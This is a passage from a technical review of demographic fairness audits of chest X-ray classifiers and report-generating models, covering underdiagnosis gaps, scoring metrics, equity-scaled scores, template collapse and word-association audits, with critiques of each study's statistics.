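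That *P* value is weak evidence. At the collection's overall rates, 666 images would include about 36 from Black patients and about 15 from Black women, and not all of those would show the finding. No rank test on 666 images could produce a *P* value that small. The researchers probably compared 1,000 random redraws of the model's results with 1,000 of the radiologists', and using more redraws lowers the *P* value without adding any patients.

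The comparison also favours the radiologists, because the reference labels are the consensus of other radiologists and so include any errors common to the profession. The model may well have had larger gaps than the radiologists, but the sample is too small to estimate how much larger, especially for Black women.

### The 100-point gap in PadChest

PadChest has labels for 174 findings, which allowed Yang and colleagues to look beyond the usual 14. They used the 39,053 images labelled by physicians and kept the 48 findings that appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected with an AUROC of at least 0.7. Underdiagnosis rates differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45.

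The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, which help patients breathe through an opening in the neck. The model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed such a tube. In PadChest as a whole, 9% of images come from patients aged 18 to 40 and 23% from patients over 80. If the tube images followed the same pattern, about 14 would come from the younger group and 38 from the older, but the true numbers could be much lower. Several images may also show the same person, since patients with these tubes often have repeated X-rays. If one group had only three images, all of one patient, an odd feature of that patient's X-rays could account for the entire result.

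A confidence interval may not reveal that a group has very few patients. The researchers computed theirs by redrawing the images at random. If the model missed all three images in a group, it also misses every image in every redraw, so the interval has no width even with so few patients. An auditor should therefore report the number of patients with the finding in each group next to the gap. It would also help to separate devices from diseases, because the staff caring for a patient with a tracheostomy already know about the tube.

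The gaps between women and men call for the same caution. The largest was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a published interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed this finding, about 51 from each sex, so sampling alone should give a margin of more than ten points on either side.

Small gaps are even less informative for rare findings. Suppose a finding appears in 50 women and 50 men, and the model misses 30% in both groups in the long run. A single test would show a gap of more than 5 points over half the time, so many of the 31 sex gaps are probably due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the age gaps. With 14 younger and 38 older patients and the same miss rate in both groups, it would produce a gap above 20 points in fewer than one test in five, yet 45 of 48 findings had a gap that large. The model almost certainly treats X-rays of younger and older patients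 differently, though the size of the difference for any particular finding is unclear.

### What the embedding reveals about a patient

Yang and colleagues also investigated why these gaps occur by testing how well patients' race, sex and age could be predicted from CheXzero's internal representation. The AUROC was 0.78 for identifying Black patients, 0.92 for women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.83 for Black women. The test images included equal numbers from each group.

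The three radiologists who took the same test by eye did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The comparison was uneven because the predictor learned from X-rays with known answers, while the radiologists had no training or feedback for this task. Still, the results show that the representation contains details that radiologists don't normally read from an X-ray.

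Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in CheXzero's representation of an image might drive the underdiagnosis, but their test can't establish that. CheXzero's pneumonia score depends only on the difference between two similarities, so it reflects where an image lies along one line, from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia". The representation contains hundreds of numbers, and a separate predictor can combine them in any way that helps it recognise race. If that combination is unrelated to the pneumonia line, the predictor can recognise a patient's race even though race doesn't affect the pneumonia score. Sourget and colleagues, who could also predict sex, age and race from the embeddings of six models, express the same reservation.

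An experiment on RAD-DINO, an image model without a text encoder, supports them. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for eight labels from different layers of the frozen model. Race was hardest to identify from the early layers, with an AUROC of 0.880 for identifying Black patients, compared with 0.951 for the late layers. If the classifiers were using race, the late layers should have produced the larger gaps. But some of the largest gaps came from the early layers, and others came from an evenly spaced set of layers from which race could be identified almost as well as from the late ones. The size of the gaps therefore had no consistent relationship with how well race could be identified. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC on data from one hospital, so missed findings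 at a threshold may not follow the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues also tried stating demographic information in the texts given to the model, such as "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

### The 2023 audit of an earlier foundation model

Before these studies, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited a proprietary foundation model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. The model was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. It turned an X-ray into a list of features and was not a vision-language model. Other developers could train their own classifiers on those features but could not change the model itself.

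Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 CheXpert X-rays from 42,884 Asian, Black and white patients. They trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the features and compared them with a standard image network trained directly on the same X-rays. They also resampled the test set to even out differences in race, age and disease frequency.

The researchers first compared men with women, and each racial group with the other two, along the three main directions in which the features varied. These directions mostly separated sick from healthy patients. Of the 12 comparisons, ten showed a significant difference for the foundation model and four for the standard network.

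Then they measured performance by Youden's J, at a threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate over all patients. For "no finding", the three classifiers' J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These differences are relative, so if the average J were 0.60, an 11% drop would bring it to about 0.53. J combines missed findings with false alarms, so these figures don't show how many more effusions the classifiers missed in Black patients.

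The foundation model also performed worse than the standard network overall, especially on enlarged hearts. Some of the group differences could therefore come from a poor fit between features learned largely from Indian patients and X-rays from California. Glocker and colleagues could not investigate this because the developers had not released enough detail about the training data. They concluded that the model might be unsafe for clinical use. That is a fair warning about this model, but it is weak evidence about foundation models trained differently.

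### Newer models

Later audits agree most about differences by age. Sourget and colleagues tested CheXzero and five similar vision-language models on 8,950 images from the MIMIC-CXR test set. They found clear differences between age groups and smaller ones by sex and race, except for Asian patients, whose results varied widely because few of them had each disease. Lotfinia and colleagues also found age differences within single hospitals. AUROC differed significantly by age for 64 of their 117 chest X-ray classifiers.

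Results on sex differences conflict. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on RAD-DINO and on MedImageInsight, a vision-language model, performed about 2% better for women, whereas Yang and Glocker found a disadvantage for women. *From Embeddings to Accuracy* tested five kinds of classifier built on MedImageInsight and found differences of at most 1.8% in average AUROC between the sexes, none of them significant. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) reports persistent gaps by both sex and race in vision-language models trained on the Stanford data. The paper mainly presents a method for reducing such gaps, so the researchers had a reason to look for baselines that showed them.

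*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* reports a 3% drop for non-White patients, smaller than the 5% drop for outpatients or the 6% drop for one manufacturer's scanners compared with the best-performing manufacturer's. Auditors who ignore where and how staff took the X-rays could easily mistake one of these larger differences for a racial gap.

Most of these newer results compare AUROCs or similar overall scores, which can hide a difference in missed findings, so they contradict Yang and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Lotfinia and colleagues did measure missed findings, using a threshold that gave each classifier 80% sensitivity on validation images. In the Stanford data, Black patients had the lowest sensitivity of three racial groups in 69 of the 117 classifiers. In the Boston data, Hispanic patients had the lowest sensitivity of four groups in 61, which Yang and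 colleagues could not have found with their grouping. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients.

These figures show a gap in the same direction as the older studies, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. None of the 117 classifiers had a statistically significant racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital. The classifiers also shared the same test patients, so the 69 of 117 results are not independent of one another. A disadvantage for Black and Hispanic patients is plausible in both hospitals, but its size is uncertain.

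The newest audit, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026), tested five open models that answer in words. It used 6,048 yes-or-no questions about NIH X-rays, such as whether an image showed a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). Each combination of sex, three age bands, seven findings, and presence or absence had 72 images, so no group could look worse only because it had more of the difficult findings. After correction for multiple tests, the study found no gap by sex or age. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points, so it could have missed smaller ones. It could not test for gaps by race because the NIH data don't record race.

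The absence of a gap is not reassuring here, because several of the models hardly worked. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" to every question about pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and missed all 432 cases. Their sensitivity was zero for women and men, young and old, so their fairness gap was also zero. The most accurate model, MedGemma, found 95% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) but also reported it in 68% of the images without it. Audits therefore need to report each group's sensitivity and false positive rate alongside the gap.

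## Scoring generated reports group by group

Researchers audit a report generator by scoring each draft against its reference report and averaging the scores for each patient group. They can choose from several scoring methods, and the choice can determine which group appears to get the worse reports.

### What each score counts

Suppose a radiologist wrote: "The heart is enlarged. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Two models draft a report from the same X-ray:

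- Draft A: "There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."
- Draft B: "Cardiomegaly. Small effusion at the left base. No evidence of pneumothorax."

Cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart, so draft B is complete. Draft A omits the enlarged heart and copies the rest word for word. The table gives both drafts' scores, ignoring punctuation and assuming that the software behind the clinical scores makes no mistakes.

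| Score | Draft A (omits the heart) | Draft B (complete) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.64 | 0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| CheXpert F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1.00 |

ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference report's words that also occur in the draft, which is 9 of 13 for draft A and 6 of 13 for draft B. ROUGE-2 is the equivalent share for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. This series has nine words for draft A and four for draft B.

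BLEU measures how much of a draft also occurs in the reference report. BLEU-1 uses single words. BLEU-4 calculates the share of matching phrases at each length from one to four words and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, so the score is zero if any share is zero. Draft B has no two-word phrase in common with the reference report, so its BLEU-4 score is zero. Every phrase in draft A matches, and it loses marks only because BLEU penalises drafts that are shorter than the reference.

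For CheXpert F1, a report labeller turns both texts into the same 14 labels. The reference report has two positive findings and draft A has one of them. Its precision, the share of its positive findings that are also in the reference, is 100%. Its recall, the share of the reference's positive findings that it includes, is 50%. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

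Many researchers now use CheXbert, a neural network that assigns the same labels. The score ignores anything outside the 14 labels, as well as the size and side of an effusion. The labeller's mistakes also affect the score, and they are more common in older patients' reports.

RadGraph F1 covers more of the text. Software marks each body part and each observation, notes whether the observation is present, uncertain or absent, and links related terms. Here it would link "enlarged" to its location, "heart", and "small" to the word it modifies, "effusion". The table uses the simplest version of the score, which compares only the marked terms. Draft B loses points because "cardiomegaly" matches neither "heart" nor "enlarged". Other versions also compare the links, so two papers can report different RadGraph scores for the same drafts. The marking model released with *RadGraph* (2021) recovered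 links with an F1 of 0.82 on reports from Boston but 0.73 on reports from Stanford. Part of any difference in scores between those hospitals could therefore come from the scoring software.

GREEN uses a language model as the judge. As *GREEN* (2024) describes it, the judge reads both reports and sorts the draft's errors into six types, each either clinically significant or not. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula:

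$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

If the judge counts the absent pneumothorax as a finding, draft A has two matches and one significant error, and draft B has three matches and no error.

### How well the scores track real errors

*RadEval* compared the scores with the number of clinically significant errors that radiologists had marked in 624 drafts, three for each of 208 studies. It used Kendall's tau, which is −1 if a higher score always goes with fewer errors and 0 if the two are unrelated. Over all drafts, GREEN did best, with a tau of only −0.18. Given two drafts with different numbers of errors, GREEN would give the one with fewer errors a higher score around 60% of the time. ROUGE, BLEU and RadGraph F1 had no significant relationship with the number of errors. The CheXbert score had a tau of +0.07, which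 means that higher scores went with slightly more errors.

BLEU did better when comparing only drafts for the same study, with a tau of −0.15. It can therefore help a developer choose between two models on the same X-rays but still be a poor guide to which of two patients got the better report. A demographic audit always compares different patients, so the relevant results are those over all drafts. The scores also do worse there, because a patient with many findings gives a model more chances to make an error, however well it writes.

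Earlier evidence was more favourable to RadGraph. The review *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes a comparison by Yu and co-workers in which RadGraph F1 followed radiologists' judgements fairly reliably, while CheXpert F1 and BLEU did not. None of these scores can establish a gap in quality by itself. Another review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, advises against letting RadGraph or label-based scores replace clinical review of individual cases. In a group audit, radiologists would therefore need to read a sample of drafts from each group.

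### An audit in which the direction of the gap depended on the score

Chen and colleagues audited two tasks on MIMIC-CXR, using 102,238 cases for training and 1,341 for testing. In the first, R2Gen, a small purpose-built model, wrote reports from X-rays. In the second, BART-large, a general text model, condensed radiologists' findings into an impression. They compared results for women and men, Black and White patients, and patients under 65 and those 65 and over.

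In both tasks, reports for women, younger patients and Black patients had higher ROUGE scores. The clinical comparison used CheXpert precision, recall and F1 across three attributes and two tasks, for 18 settings in total. Reports for women, older patients and White patients scored higher in 15 of them.

An auditor using only the ROUGE scores would conclude that these models serve White and older patients worse, while one using only the CheXpert scores would mostly conclude the opposite. The scores agree only on sex, with reports for women scoring higher on both. This is surprising because models in the 2020 and 2021 classifier audits usually missed more disease in women. The new results don't strictly conflict with the earlier ones, because CheXpert F1 also penalises false alarms and the summarising model never sees an image.

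The result in 15 of 18 settings is weaker evidence than it appears, because the settings are far from independent. Precision, recall and F1 are measured on the same drafts, and F1 is calculated from the other two. The test set also includes only about 260 Black patients if it has the same racial mix as the training set.

Chen and colleagues also compared groups defined by two attributes and found significant differences in 16 of 18 comparisons. But they chose the groups with the largest disparities, so a high count is to be expected. On CheXpert, the gap between White women and Black men was larger than the gap between races or between sexes. The race and sex gaps could add up to this without any further disadvantage specific to Black men. For example, if women score 2 points above men and White patients score 2 points above Black patients, White women would score 4 points above Black men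 if the gaps simply add.

### The reasons Chen and colleagues give

Their first explanation is the length of the reference report. ROUGE scores tended to be lower when the reference was longer (correlation −0.21). Older patients' texts averaged 62.89 words, compared with 60.23 for younger patients, which fits the older group's lower ROUGE scores.

The difference in report length would affect scores in the right direction, but the effect seems too small to explain the age gap. Even if report length had a standard deviation of only 10 words, which would make a 2.7-word difference relatively large, a correlation of −0.21 implies that the older group's ROUGE score would be just 0.06 standard deviations lower. That is about the random error when comparing two halves of a test set of 1,341. Length probably contributes to the age gap, but if the gap is real, something else must contribute more.

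The second explanation is the number of positive findings, which had a correlation of 0.26 with the CheXpert score. Chen and colleagues infer that the models tend to write about disease rather than produce text that mentions none, which helps their scores on patients who are ill. The way F1 is calculated would also favour such patients. For example, suppose a model finds 80% of effusions and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without one. In a group of 100 patients, 40 of whom have an effusion, it would find 32, miss 8 and raise 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. In another group of 100, only 10 of whom have one, it would find 8, miss 2 and raise 9 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.59. An audit would show a gap of 23 points even though the model's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both groups.

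A difference in CheXpert F1 is therefore hard to interpret unless the groups are equally ill. The age groups in this audit nearly were, averaging 5.13 observation labels for older patients and 5.01 for younger ones, so disease frequency explains little of the age gap unless a few labels differed much more than the average. Disease frequency explains the racial gap even less well in the one example given, because Black patients were 7% more likely than White patients to have a pneumonia diagnosis, which should have raised their CheXpert scores.

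The third explanation is the number of training cases, which had a correlation of 0.26 with a group's ROUGE score. Chen and colleagues write that older patients had fewer training cases, 45% against 54%, but their table lists 55,902 older and 46,336 younger patients, making the older group 55% of the total. The percentages in the table appear to be swapped. If the counts are right, the older group had more training cases and still scored lower on ROUGE, so the number of cases doesn't explain the age gap. It doesn't explain the race gap either, since Black patients had higher ROUGE scores than White patients despite having less than a third as many training cases.

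Chen and colleagues also added male cases until men and women were equally represented, but the gap between the sexes remained. This result was almost inevitable, because men already made up 49.2% of the training set and balancing it added only about 1,700 cases.

### Two definitions of one fairness gap

To express the size of a gap, Chen and colleagues introduced a "metric-aware fairness difference". In words, they describe it as the usual fairness gap between the best and worst groups. Their formula is different:

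$$\text{MFD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{Metric}_{\text{subgroup 1}}(i) - \text{Metric}_{\text{subgroup 2}}(i)\right|$$

In the formula, *i* stands for an instance, such as one patient's report, so the tenth woman in a dataset is compared with the tenth man. But those two patients have no particular connection, and the groups may differ in size. Suppose that two women score 0.2 and 0.6 and two men also score 0.2 and 0.6. The groups have the same average, so the gap described in words is zero. The formula also gives zero if the men are listed in the same order as the women, but 0.4 if they are listed in reverse.

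The formula would make sense if *i* stood for a repeated run of the experiment and each term compared two group averages. The researchers repeated their experiments at least five times, so this may be what they calculated. The difference matters when someone uses the measure to show that a new training method narrows gaps, because the value of the formula as written would also fall if reports became more alike in quality within each group.

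### Gaps in newer models

R2Gen and BART are much smaller than the models that now draft reports. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a training method for reducing gaps, but it first measures the gaps in open models released in 2024 and 2025. LLaVA-Rad and CheXagent specialise in chest X-rays, MedGemma is a broader medical model, and Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-VL2 are general ones. The audit used MIMIC-CXR and grouped patients by age (up to 45, 45 to 65, and over 65) and race (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and "Others"). The fairness gaps below are in GREEN points, on a scale of 0 to 100.

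| Model | Overall GREEN | Gap by race | Gap by age | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.82 | 8.02 | 16.91 | 2.29 |
| MedGemma-27B | 22.45 | 4.73 | 5.70 | 1.51 |
| MedGemma-4B | 20.02 | 2.96 | 5.61 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.10 | 1.88 | 3.92 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 14.16 | 3.34 | 4.64 | 0.51 |

Every model had its largest gap by age and its smallest by sex. LLaVA-Rad had the largest gaps in points, but its reports also scored highest overall, and a model that scores 14 overall has less room for a gap than one that scores 36. LLaVA-Rad's age gap was still the largest as a share of overall score, at 47%, compared with 24% to 33% for the others. Its racial gap was 22% of its overall score, close to the 24% for DeepSeek-VL2.

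A word-overlap score would have hidden most of LLaVA-Rad's age gap. The gap was 3.61 points out of 38.17 (9%) on BLEU-1, but 19.97 out of 29.80 (67%) on RadGraph F1. The model matched the radiologists' wording about equally well at all ages, but how well it matched their clinical content varied widely with age. BLEU-4 is of almost no use in auditing the general models. MedGemma-27B had a racial gap of just 0.06 points on that score, but its overall BLEU-4 was 1.82, so it shared few longer phrases with the reference reports of any group.

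Bhosale and colleagues report that Black patients almost always had the best GREEN and BLEU-4 scores in the baseline models, while White patients, by far the largest group in the data, never did. This is good evidence that more training cases don't guarantee better reports. The result differs from the audit by Chen and colleagues, in which White patients usually did better on the clinical score, but the two studies used different models and clinical scores. GREEN can give credit for correctly stating that something is absent, while CheXpert F1 normally counts only positive findings, so a group with many healthy patients could score well on GREEN and badly on CheXpert F1.

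Some of the racial gap could also come from age, since the racial groups in MIMIC-CXR have different age profiles, so Bhosale and colleagues compared racial groups within the same age and sex. LLaVA-Rad's racial gap in GREEN fell from 8.0 to 6.3 points, so most of it remained. The age gap hardly changed when race and sex were held constant, going from 16.9 to 17.3 points. These figures are less certain than the overall ones because each comparison uses fewer patients. The paper's group counts for the test split add up to 2,000 cases, with only 87 from the youngest age group, 77 from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. A gap between the best and worst of several groups can easily depend on one of these small groups.

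A further check paired each patient with one from another group who had the same CheXpert labels and a similar X-ray, as measured by an image model. The racial gap for LLaVA-Rad rose to 24.5 GREEN points, three times the gap between group averages. If this figure averages the absolute differences between paired patients, as its size suggests, it has the same weakness as the formula of Chen and colleagues. Two similar patients of the same race would also get drafts of different quality, and without a comparison to same-race pairs, nobody can tell how much of the 24.5 points is related to race.

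All five models in the table had a larger age gap, as a share of the overall score, on the Spanish PadChest collection. LLaVA-Rad had an overall GREEN score of 39.78 and an age gap of 31.52. For CheXagent, the published scores imply an age gap of about 21.6 points, almost as large as its overall score of 21.92. Patients over 65 were the largest group but never had the highest score.

The reference reports in that test may be unreliable. ChatGPT translated them from Spanish, and a second language model then extracted the findings. The prompt for the extraction includes a sample answer that moves a patient's chronic inflammatory changes from the findings to the impression. Bhosale and colleagues scored only the findings, so a draft that correctly mentioned such changes could score lower. If older patients have more of these changes, the processing would particularly lower the scores of drafts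 about them.

*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* tested a still newer model, Microsoft's UniRG-CXR, on 200 studies from CheXpert Plus and found no significant difference by sex, age or race. The result is compatible with equal performance, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial disadvantage for non-White women. They scored 0.92 and White women 1.13 on RadCliQ, which combines BLEU, RadGraph F1 and two other measures of similarity, and which the paper inverted so that higher is better. That difference is nearly as large as UniRG-CXR's lead of 0.25 over an older model, MAIRA-2, on the Boston data.

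### The equity-scaled score and its units

As with classifiers, a small gap can hide poor performance for everyone. Qwen2.5 had the smallest gaps by race, age and sex in the table above, with less than half of LLaVA-Rad's overall score. Bhosale and colleagues therefore rank models by an equity-scaled score, which rewards overall quality and penalises the gap:

$$\text{equity-scaled score} = \frac{\text{overall score}}{1 + \text{gap}}$$

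Equity-scaled scores come from work on classifiers. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) credits Luo and co-workers with a version for AUROC, which they used for a model that detects glaucoma. Later papers don't all define the gap in the same way, so equity-scaled scores from different papers are not comparable. *Fair-MoE* (2025) adds up each group's distance from the overall AUROC, *FairMedFM* (2024) uses the standard deviation across groups, and Bhosale and colleagues use the difference between the best and worst groups.

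More seriously, the result depends on the units. The 1 in the formula stays the same whether the gap is 31.52 on a scale of 0 to 100 or 0.3152 on a scale of 0 to 1. The two models below show the effect, using GREEN on PadChest by age. The writer calculated the scores in the last column, which do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Overall GREEN | Age gap | Equity-scaled, 0–100 scale | Equity-scaled, 0–1 scale |
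|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 39.78 | 31.52 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 10.44 | 4.18 | 2.02 | 0.10 |

The same judge scored the same drafts for the same patients on two scales. DeepSeek-VL2 looks clearly better on the scale of 0 to 100, but LLaVA-Rad scores three times as high on the scale of 0 to 1.

The equity-scaled score divides the overall score by 1 plus the gap, so the choice of units determines how much report quality an auditor would give up for a smaller gap. On a scale of 0 to 100, a gap of 30 points makes the result close to the overall score divided by the gap, and a weak model with a small gap can easily outrank a better model with a larger one. On a scale of 0 to 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so even the worst possible gap only halves the overall score, and the ranking mostly follows overall quality. If the overall score stays the same, cutting a gap from 4 points to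 2 raises the equity-scaled score by 67% on the 0-to-100 scale, while the same change, from 0.04 to 0.02, raises it by 2% on the 0-to-1 scale.

Earlier studies of classifiers seem to have expressed the gaps as fractions. *FairEnc* (2026) lists a glaucoma model with an overall AUROC of 73.79%, group values of 71.67% and 76.33%, and an equity-scaled value of 70.51%. The formula gives that equity-scaled value only if the gaps are fractions. With gaps in percentage points, the result would be about 13.

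Bhosale and colleagues noticed that some general models had better equity-scaled GREEN scores than their own model on race and age, and they attribute this to the general models' low overall quality combined with small gaps between groups. The units are a large part of the reason, because if the scores were on a scale of 0 to 1, LLaVA-Rad would lead all four other models in the MIMIC-CXR table on race, age and sex.

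The larger scale also makes the score very sensitive to small changes in a gap near zero. On PadChest, LLaVA-Rad had a BLEU-1 of 25.01 and a gap of 0.02 points between women and men, which gave an equity-scaled score of 24.52. A gap of one point would have cut that to 12.5. Bhosale and colleagues found wide confidence intervals when they resampled their MIMIC-CXR data, and they advise reading the intervals alongside the scores.

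## Finding clinical terms that generated reports drop or tie to one sex

A model can also have small demographic gaps because it writes the same few generic normal reports for most patients. Researchers call this template collapse. The reports read well but leave out details specific to each patient.

*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that report chest CT repeat the same text. CT-CHAT wrote the same normal report for 452 of 1,564 scans (28.9%), while the radiologists' most frequent report appeared 13 times (0.8%). Another model, SAMF, used just six reports for 80% of the scans. It had the highest ROUGE-L of the five systems compared (0.388) but the lowest F1 for findings (0.097), and it mentioned none of the 112 pericardial effusions (fluid around the heart).

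Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suspect that the training objective causes generated reports to omit findings. A report generator learns to predict the next word of radiologists' reports, and since most findings are absent from any given scan, sentences describing normal results are usually the safest guess. One of their experiments supports this explanation, showing that an image encoder picked up many findings that the generated reports left out. A simple classifier detected abnormalities from the encoder's output with an F1 of 0.512, but a language model that learned to write reports from the same encoder reached only 0.193.

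### Why one normal report scores well

*Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) compared a single fixed normal report with every radiologist's report in two collections. The fixed report's GREEN score was 0.160 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.615 on OpenI, a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays. The most common report in the training data scored 0.649 on OpenI, and no model given one frontal image beat it. A normal report can score this well because radiologists also write that the lungs are clear and that there is no effusion. The fixed report does much worse on F1 averaged over the 14 CheXbert labels, scoring 0.040 on OpenI and 0.008 on MIMIC-CXR.

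In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) found the same split in CT. On three of four datasets, a fixed normal report ranked first on BERTScore, which compares words using numerical representations of their meaning in context. That report ranked last on label F1 wherever the researchers computed that score.

A model that ignored the image could therefore appear, on GREEN or BERTScore, to serve younger patients better than older ones if fewer of the younger patients were ill. Corbière and colleagues suggest publishing the fixed report's error count for every benchmark. An auditor could easily do the same for each patient group, then subtract the fixed report's gap between groups from the model's gap to see how much remains.

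### Comparing words in women's and men's reports

Parikh and colleagues designed an audit to find the words that generated reports drop, which none of these scores identifies. They remove common words such as "the" and count each remaining word in four sets of reports: human-written and generated reports for women, and the same two for men.

For one word in the human reports, let $c_F$ and $c_M$ be its counts in women's and men's reports, $N_F$ and $N_M$ the total number of words in each, and $V$ the number of different words. The smoothed log ratio is

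$$s = \ln\frac{(c_F + 0.1)/(N_F + 0.1V)}{(c_M + 0.1)/(N_M + 0.1V)}$$

A positive value means the word is more common in women's reports. Adding 0.1 to each count keeps the ratio finite when a word never occurs for one sex. Monroe and co-workers developed this type of method in 2008 because rare words tend to dominate simpler comparisons, as *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) explains.

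The next step divides the log ratio by its estimated standard error, which is large for rare words:

$$z = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_F + 0.1} + \dfrac{1}{c_M + 0.1}}}$$

The auditor repeats both steps for the generated reports and then standardises the change between the two log ratios:

$$d = \frac{s_{\text{generated}} - s_{\text{human}}}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{generated}}^2 + SE_{\text{human}}^2}}$$

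Parikh and colleagues call $d$ the word's displacement. They flag a word if $d$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and they correct for testing many words.

Take "mastectomy", the removal of a breast, with invented counts and the same total number of words in all four sets of reports.

| | Women's reports | Men's reports | Log ratio | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 2 | 2.95 | 0.71 | 4.17 |
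| Generated | 6 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Radiologists used the word about 19 times as often for women as for men, while the model used it almost equally for both sexes. The displacement is (0.18 − 2.95)/0.93, or about −3.0, so the audit flags the word.

The method compares ratios, so it can miss omissions. If the model had written "mastectomy" 20 times for women and once for men, it would have left out half of the mentions, but the log ratio would be 2.91 and the audit would classify the word as stable. The published formula even fails for a word that the model never writes. When both generated counts are zero, the standard error rises to 4.5, and the displacement in this example is only −0.65.

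Words that radiologists use for only one sex cause a similar problem. A word used 20 times for women and once for men gets a z of 2.97, but a word used 20 times for women and never for men gets 1.67, too low to count as a strong association. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* adds the word's frequency in all the texts combined to each count, instead of a constant 0.1. With the same standard error formula, the word never used for men would score about 2.5.

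### Erasure, new bias and bias flip

Parikh and colleagues sort the flagged words by their z in the two sets of reports.

| Category | Human reports | Generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Strong association with one sex (z beyond ±2) | Little or none (z within ±1) |
| New bias | Little or none (z within ±1) | Association with one sex (z at or beyond ±1) |
| Bias flip | Association with one sex | Association with the other sex |

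A flagged word counts as preserved if it keeps its association with the same sex. "Mastectomy" in the example is an erasure, because its z falls from 4.17 to 0.30.

A summary score, Weighted Association Erasure (WAE), combines all the words:

$$\text{WAE} = \frac{\sum_w n(w)\, d(w)^2}{\sum_w n(w)}$$

Here $n(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs, either in the generated reports or in the human ones. WAE is an average of squared displacements that gives more weight to common words. Squaring removes the direction of each change, so the score doesn't distinguish a lost association from a new one.

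### Six ways of choosing the next word

Parikh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, on 60,000 ReXGradient-160K examples, half from women and half from men. They then had it write reports for their 2,000 sex-balanced test cases. Findings sections in this collection average only about 32 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Zhang and colleagues, so two normal reports have little room to differ.

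The researchers varied only the decoding strategy, which is the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual options. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Beam search keeps several candidate texts, here four, and extends the most probable ones. The other strategies draw words at random. Raising the temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. Top-k draws from a fixed number of the most probable words, here 50, and top-p draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.9.

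| Strategy | BERTScore | Unique reports | Erased words | New biases | Bias flips | WAE, weighted by generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.78 | 0.3% | 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.49 |
| Beam search | 0.78 | 0.5% | 35 | 3 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.76 | 36.3% | 17 | 41 | 16 | 4.95 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.73 | 97.05% | 4 | 45 | 33 | 33.81 |
| Top-k | 0.71 | 100% | 5 | 25 | 44 | 12.90 |
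| Top-p | 0.69 | 100% | 3 | 65 | 69 | 13.27 |

With greedy decoding, the model wrote only about six different reports for 2,000 patients, whereas 82.45% of the radiologists' reports were unique. Greedy decoding still tied for the best BERTScore, so a developer who chose a strategy by its text scores would probably pick one of the two that produced repetitive reports. The dropped words included "mastectomy", which radiologists used mainly for women, and "AICD", an implanted defibrillator, which they used mainly for men. Presacan and colleagues found that strategies without randomness also scored slightly higher on ROUGE across five medical writing tasks, by a median of 0.0029.

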